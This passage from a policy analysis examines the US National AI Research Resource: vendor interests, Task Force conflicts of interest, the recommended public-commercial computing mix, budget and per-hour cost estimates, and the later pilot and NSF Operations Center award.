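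| Microsoft | Cloud computing | Services from several providers, added to on-premise machines |
| Oracle | Cloud computing | Government, academic and commercial clouds from several suppliers, and no infrastructure of the NAIRR's own |
| IBM | Cloud computing, supercomputers, software for linking clouds | A federation of commercial clouds and other machines that follow open standards |
| Nvidia | Chips for owned and rented machines | Modernised public centres linked to commercial clouds, and new data centres if needed |
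| HPE | Supercomputers | More money for existing public centres, with commercial clouds as a supplement |

None of the seven wanted a resource made up only of new government machines. Even Google and Oracle, which opposed building a new system, wanted programs to move easily between clouds. This was sensible advice, and it also suited them because Amazon had the largest share of the cloud market and smaller rivals had more to gain if customers could switch.

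HPE argued that expanding existing centres would be much cheaper than starting new ones. Those centres were among its best customers. Nvidia could expect to sell chips whichever way the Task Force decided. In the second round of comments, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022), a business lobby, also favoured a "federated, hybrid cloud-enabled" resource, one that combines commercial clouds with other machines.

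Universities and laboratories could gain from hosting equipment and supporting its users. Northeastern University, which shares a computing centre with four other Massachusetts universities and university systems, told OSTP and NSF that spending on training should equal spending on equipment, and that universities with strong AI programmes were well placed to provide the training. John Feddema, David Stracuzzi and James Stewart called a commercial cloud "an excellent choice", although their employer, Sandia National Laboratories, has supercomputers of its own. AI Now and Data & Society also had a stake, since they wanted more money for the kind of research they do.

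### The Task Force and Stanford

At least five of the 12 Task Force members worked for organisations that could gain from the result. Andrew Moore came from Google Cloud. Dan Stanzione directed the Texas Advanced Computing Center, which ran Stampede2, and Frederick Streitz came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Michael Norman had an interest in both options because he came from UC San Diego, whose supercomputer center hosts public machines and runs CloudBank. Fei-Fei Li co-directed Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which had first proposed the resource.

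People who know how to run large computers usually work for organizations that own them. Only one of the five came from a company that sells cloud computing, while three came from institutions that run public machines, so the membership did not obviously favor renting. However, AI Now and Data & Society cited a July 2021 letter in which civil rights and technology groups complained that the Task Force had no civil rights representatives.

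Stanford was involved at almost every stage. Ho and colleagues disclosed that the university had lobbied for the law that created the Task Force, and that Russell Wald, one of the white paper's four main authors, had built a coalition and lobbied Congress for it. The institute that commissioned the paper received money and cloud computing from Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others. Ho's laboratory had received cloud credits from Microsoft and Google, and Jennifer King had received research gifts from Facebook, Mozilla and Accenture in an earlier job. The institute's policy bars donors from choosing research topics or blocking publication, and Ho and colleagues wrote that no donor had any part in their work.

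These ties are a reason to check the paper's assumptions, especially its confidence that a national resource was worth having, but they do not seem to have biased it towards renting. Ho and colleagues published cost estimates that made Amazon look very expensive, and they recommended a publicly owned pilot even though Etchemendy had called building a supercomputer centre a mistake. They had also consulted critics. Brittany Smith of Data & Society and someone from AI Now attended their workshop in August 2021, two months before the two institutes advised the Task Force to drop the idea of a national resource.

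## What the Task Force recommended and what was built

The Task Force recommended a mix of public and commercial computing in its interim report of May 2022 and again in its final report of January 2023. It left the proportions to later competitions for federal money, most of which have not taken place on the scale it planned.

### The public meetings

The NAIRR Task Force published a list of the outside experts who briefed it, with their topics but not their arguments. At the first meeting, on July 28, 2021, Andrea Norris and Nick Weber of NIH presented STRIDES, the agency's cloud discount program. On August 20, five people spoke about ownership, governance and administration. They came from the University of Michigan, NSF, Oak Ridge, the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois and the San Diego Supercomputer Center. All five organisations run or pay for public machines,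 and nobody from a cloud company spoke in that session. The October meeting covered data, the user interface and educational tools.

The Task Force also heard from the cloud companies, which submitted written comments, and Andrew Moore of Google Cloud was a member. But the people who explained to the Task Force what owning computing systems involved mostly knew about it from the public sector. One of them, Manish Parashar of NSF, became co-chair in October 2021, and another, Frank Würthwein of San Diego, now directs the centre that will run the NAIRR.

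### The interim report

In its interim report, the NAIRR Task Force already wanted "a federated mix of on-premise and commercial computational resources". In a federation, each owner keeps running its own system but follows common rules, so researchers can reach all the systems through one website. The Task Force asked agencies to open up computers that were "federally funded or federally owned", so it distinguished the two, but it expressed no preference between them. It also thought the NAIRR need not duplicate existing systems, and that its manager could leave a component to others who could supply it more efficiently and cheaply.

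The pages on "ownership and administration" are almost entirely about who should manage the resource. The Task Force considered a single agency, an office run jointly by several agencies, a university, a consortium and a federally funded research centre. A single agency would be clearly responsible, but it might neglect researchers outside its mission, and federal purchasing rules could slow it down. The Task Force therefore recommended an independent manager outside government. This answered Congress's question, which was about who would be responsible for the resource, not who would own the hardware.

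The Task Force changed part of the management plan in its final report. It dropped a proposed board of governors because two sets of overseers might give conflicting instructions, and it named NSF the "administrative home" by majority opinion. The report does not record who disagreed or why.

### The final design

Under the final plan, Congress would give several agencies money for computing. Senior officials from those agencies would sit on a Steering Committee that set the NAIRR's direction and chose the resource providers, which could be universities, laboratories or companies. An office at NSF with eight to ten federal staff would run the competitions. NSF would also pay the Operating Entity, a non-government organisation, to build the website, hand out computing time and help users.

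The NAIRR Task Force wrote that the Operating Entity "should not itself operate the totality of the computer hardware". It could run some machines but would rely on the providers for the rest.

A researcher would log in once, apply for credits and choose a machine to spend them on. Staff would answer small requests, worth about $1,000, within two weeks. Larger requests would go to a quarterly review panel, which could send the researcher to a different machine. Existing approval procedures would still apply to government-owned computers, so a researcher who wanted time at a national laboratory would also need the laboratory's approval.

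The first competition would pay for more AI hardware at existing computing centres. Meanwhile, the Operating Entity would negotiate at least one discounted contract with a commercial cloud provider. Later competitions would be open to any new system, cloud or on-premise. The Task Force wanted the cloud contracts for speed and convenience rather than price, the same reasons given in the government's earlier advice on cloud computing. The contracts would quickly give researchers the latest technology and access to datasets already stored in the cloud.

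The Task Force also wanted at least one supercomputer able to train a model with a trillion parameters. The NAIRR could use an existing machine or buy a new one. The requirement was loose because it set no time limit and no amount of training data. With common training methods, a trillion-parameter model takes up about 16 terabytes of memory, which 200 of the larger-memory A100 chips could hold. But at typical speeds, those chips would need more than two years to train it on as much text as OpenAI used for GPT-3. A useful machine would need thousands of GPUs with very fast links between them, and either a national laboratory or a cloud company could have supplied one.

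### What the competitions had to settle

The Task Force wrote that the "exact balance of computational resources" would depend on the results of the competitions. Officials would judge bids on scientific and technical merit, cost effectiveness and how well each system would advance and widen access to AI research. No rule required federal ownership or reserved a share for public or commercial providers. If cloud companies had made the best offers, the NAIRR could have rented most of its computing.

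Taking bids was a reasonable way to handle a question that depended on prices, because bidders would have had to commit to real ones. But it would have worked only if officials compared the bids on equal terms. A university that already has a building and staff can leave part of their cost out of its bid, while a cloud company has to recover all its costs through its prices. The final report has no method for dealing with this difference.

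Parts of the Task Force's plan would have reduced lock-in, though the Task Force did not discuss it by name. The Operating Entity would specify a standard set of open-source software, packaged so that it ran on every provider's machines. Providers would compete again from the sixth year, and the NAIRR could drop one that performed badly.

The plan for data, however, favored commercial clouds. NIH had put more than 36 petabytes of genetic data on two of them, and NOAA had put 10 petabytes of public data on three. The Task Force wanted the Operating Entity to copy this approach. Researchers would have had a choice of two or three companies, but because the data would be on those companies' clouds, they would also have had a strong reason to compute there instead of on a public machine. IBM had warned about this "data gravity".

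The Task Force set limits that would have spread the money among providers. It capped awards at $200 million and wanted at least six in each $750 million round, with at least 18 providers once the NAIRR was fully running. No award could therefore take more than 27% of a round. But the cap applied to each award, and the plan did not say whether one company could win several. The plan also did not limit dependence on a single chip maker. The Task Force asked for a variety of hardware, including at least one experimental system without the usual processors, but every large machine could still have used Nvidia's chips.

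### What the budget assumes

The Task Force put the cost at about $2.6 billion over six years. That included $2.25 billion for resource providers, $370 million for the Operating Entity and $30 million for outside evaluation. A new $750 million round every two years would fund a group of providers for six years. After three rounds, about a third of the equipment would be less than two years old at any time. Staggering the purchases was a sensible answer to the worry that a public machine would soon be obsolete, because the NAIRR would never depend on a single purchase.

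The Task Force budgeted its largest award, $200 million, for a machine that would be bought rather than rented. The award would include $90 million for buying equipment, an expense a cloud customer would not have, and $110 million for running it. The operating figure comes from a rule that a year's operation should cost no more than 20% of the purchase price, which makes $108 million over six years. The Task Force accepted that other providers would have different costs.

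The Task Force based the total on what one unnamed agency had spent on advanced computing from 2016 to 2021, and scaled that up because researchers had asked for more computing time than was available. That came to about $53,000 per user over the six years, or nearly $9,000 a year. The NAIRR was eventually supposed to have capacity for 150,000 researchers, which would leave about $2,500 a year for each. Since the Task Force expected the average user to need about as much computing as a typical supercomputer user, it seems to have been counting on much cheaper computing.

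### The implied price of an hour

The first round was supposed to provide 48 to 60 million node-hours, counted on servers with four GPUs. If that is the yearly amount, the budgeted $750 million over six years, or $125 million a year, implies a price of about $2.10 to $2.60 per node-hour.

The Task Force did not publish this price or say explicitly that the 48 to 60 million hours were annual. But it said the same capacity could serve 25,000 researchers and up to 40 teams "per year" working on problems the size of GPT-3, which suggests an annual figure. If the hours were a total for all six years, the price would be $12.50 to $15.60 an hour, about what a cloud company charged for occasional use.

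The cost of hardware also supports the annual reading. To supply 48 to 60 million hours a year, the NAIRR would need roughly 5,500 to 6,800 servers running constantly. If 45% of the round were spent on equipment, as in the largest awards, each server would cost about $50,000 to $60,000, a plausible price at the time for one with four GPUs. If the hours were instead a six-year total, each server would cost six times as much.

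Amazon's US list prices in 2022 were well above the implied price:

| Four GPUs for one hour | Price |
|---|---|
| Implied by the NAIRR budget | $2.10 to $2.60 |
| Amazon, V100 chips, three-year commitment | about $4.20 |
| Amazon, V100 chips, no commitment | about $12.20 |
| Amazon, A100 chips, three-year commitment | about $5.80 |
| Amazon, A100 chips, no commitment | about $16.40 |

The A100 prices are half the price of an eight-GPU server. The older V100s are probably the fairer comparison. The Task Force's figures allow about 2.3 to 3.5 million GPU-hours for each GPT-3 problem, and a widely quoted estimate for training GPT-3 on V100s is about 3.1 million GPU-hours.

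Even with a three-year commitment, Amazon would have had to cut its V100 price by another 38% to 50% to match the budget. The true gap was larger, since the $750 million also had to cover data, software and training. A publicly owned machine could plausibly have met the target, as the estimate of $2.35 for Frontier, whose servers also hold four GPUs, falls in the middle of the range.

The plan therefore allowed officials to rent all the computing, but the budget was too small for that. If they had spent half the money on V100s at Amazon's three-year rate and half on machines that cost $2.35 an hour, they would have got about 22% fewer hours than by spending it all on the cheaper machines. Faster access and newer chips might have been worth the lost hours, but the Task Force never set out this trade-off.

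### The draft law and the bills

The Task Force attached a draft bill to its report. The bill would have required a mix of computing that included "public cloud providers" and at least one large supercomputer for machine learning. A "public cloud" is one that any customer can rent, usually from a private company. The bill did not say who should own the supercomputer or how much to spend on each part. It would have authorised $440 million a year from 2023 to 2028, but Congress would still have had to provide the money in its annual budgets.

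Members of both parties introduced a similar bill, the CREATE AI Act, in July 2023. Committees in both houses approved it in 2024, but it expired in January 2025 without becoming law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer introduced it again that March.

### The pilot

The Task Force had also suggested starting a pilot at once on existing machines, with extra federal money for the additional use. President Biden ordered one in October 2023, and NSF launched it in January 2024. The pilot combined public computers, including Summit at Oak Ridge and NSF-funded machines at universities, with contributions from companies. Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits.

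Donations were a fourth option beside building, renting and spending the money on something else. They spared the government the high price of cloud computing and addressed one of the critics' main objections, that the government would be subsidising the companies. But a donor decides how much to give and when to stop, whereas the Task Force had wanted contracts with common terms and regular evaluations. Students can also form the same habits with donated credits as with purchased ones.

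Federally owned computers could also be withdrawn. Oak Ridge retired Summit in November 2024, less than a year after the pilot began, but the lab had given notice and the machine had been running for six years.

In September 2026, NSF reported that the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects, with over 25 private-sector partners. One project featured in NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* is training a model to identify insects, weeds and plant diseases from more than 134 million pairs of images and descriptions. NSF's figures count projects and partners, not node-hours, so they don't show how much of the work ran on public machines and how much on donated cloud time. The project count is also much smaller than the 50,000 researchers the Task Force had hoped to serve in the first stage.

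The pilot is therefore good evidence that researchers want the resource and that one programme can offer both public and commercial computing. We can learn little from it about which is cheaper, because the companies donated their services, or about whether the government could negotiate good cloud contracts.

### The Operations Center

The Trump administration kept the NAIRR but wanted a smaller version. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a "lean and sustainable" organisation to run it. That September, NSF invited bids in *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), with full proposals due in February 2026. NSF intends the new organisation to turn the successful parts of the pilot into a lasting national resource.

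NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run the new NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Bruch (2026) reported in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* on September 1 that the award is $35 million over five years. The Operations Center will build the website, coordinate public and private providers, train users and take over suitable parts of the pilot.

The Operations Center is close to the Operating Entity that the Task Force described, but it comes much later and has far less money. The Task Force wanted the organisation in place within a year of its report, but the award took more than three and a half years. The Task Force also budgeted $310 million for the first five years, nearly nine times what the Center will receive. The Center will get $7 million a year, less than the $10 million the Task Force set aside for the website and connecting providers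 alone. Some of the difference may be because the Center has a narrower job, since the Task Force's figure included $15 million a year for research and technology development.

The choice of operator also revives the question of who stood to gain, because both centres run public machines that could supply the NAIRR. Dan Stanzione, the Task Force member who directs the Texas centre, told Bruch that the project would complement the large, NSF-funded Leadership-Class Computing Facility, which his centre leads and which will provide computing for NAIRR users. Organisations with this much experience were obvious candidates, and the Task Force had expected universities to apply. But the Operations Center will coordinate cloud companies and other universities while its own partners also supply computing. The Task Force's plan addressed this by having a committee of federal agencies choose the providers,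 a safeguard that matters more now that the coordinator is also a supplier.

### Computing for the permanent resource

The Leadership-Class Computing Facility is the most substantial public computing project connected with the NAIRR. NSF described it as a key element of the future resource. Its partner sites include supercomputing centres in Illinois, Pittsburgh and San Diego. As with Stampede2, the federal government pays and a university runs the machine. NSF planned the facility for science in general, so NAIRR users will have to share it.

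In August 2026, NSF also announced $100 million for State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, partnerships in which state and local governments, universities, companies and charities will expand access to computing. The program is the closest so far to the Task Force's competitions for providers, but its funding is less than a seventh of one $750 million round. States and charities may add their own money. The partnerships could also lead to forms of ownership that the Task Force hardly discussed, such as a machine that a state pays for and several universities share.

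Hardware has also become more expensive. *Future Directions for NSF's Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, a National Academies study that NSF requested, found that the number of users and the cost of hardware were both rising faster than public investment. It recommended partnerships with other agencies and vendors. The Task Force's budget had depended on computing getting cheaper. A $750 million round would probably buy fewer servers today than the Task Force expected, although each would be much faster.
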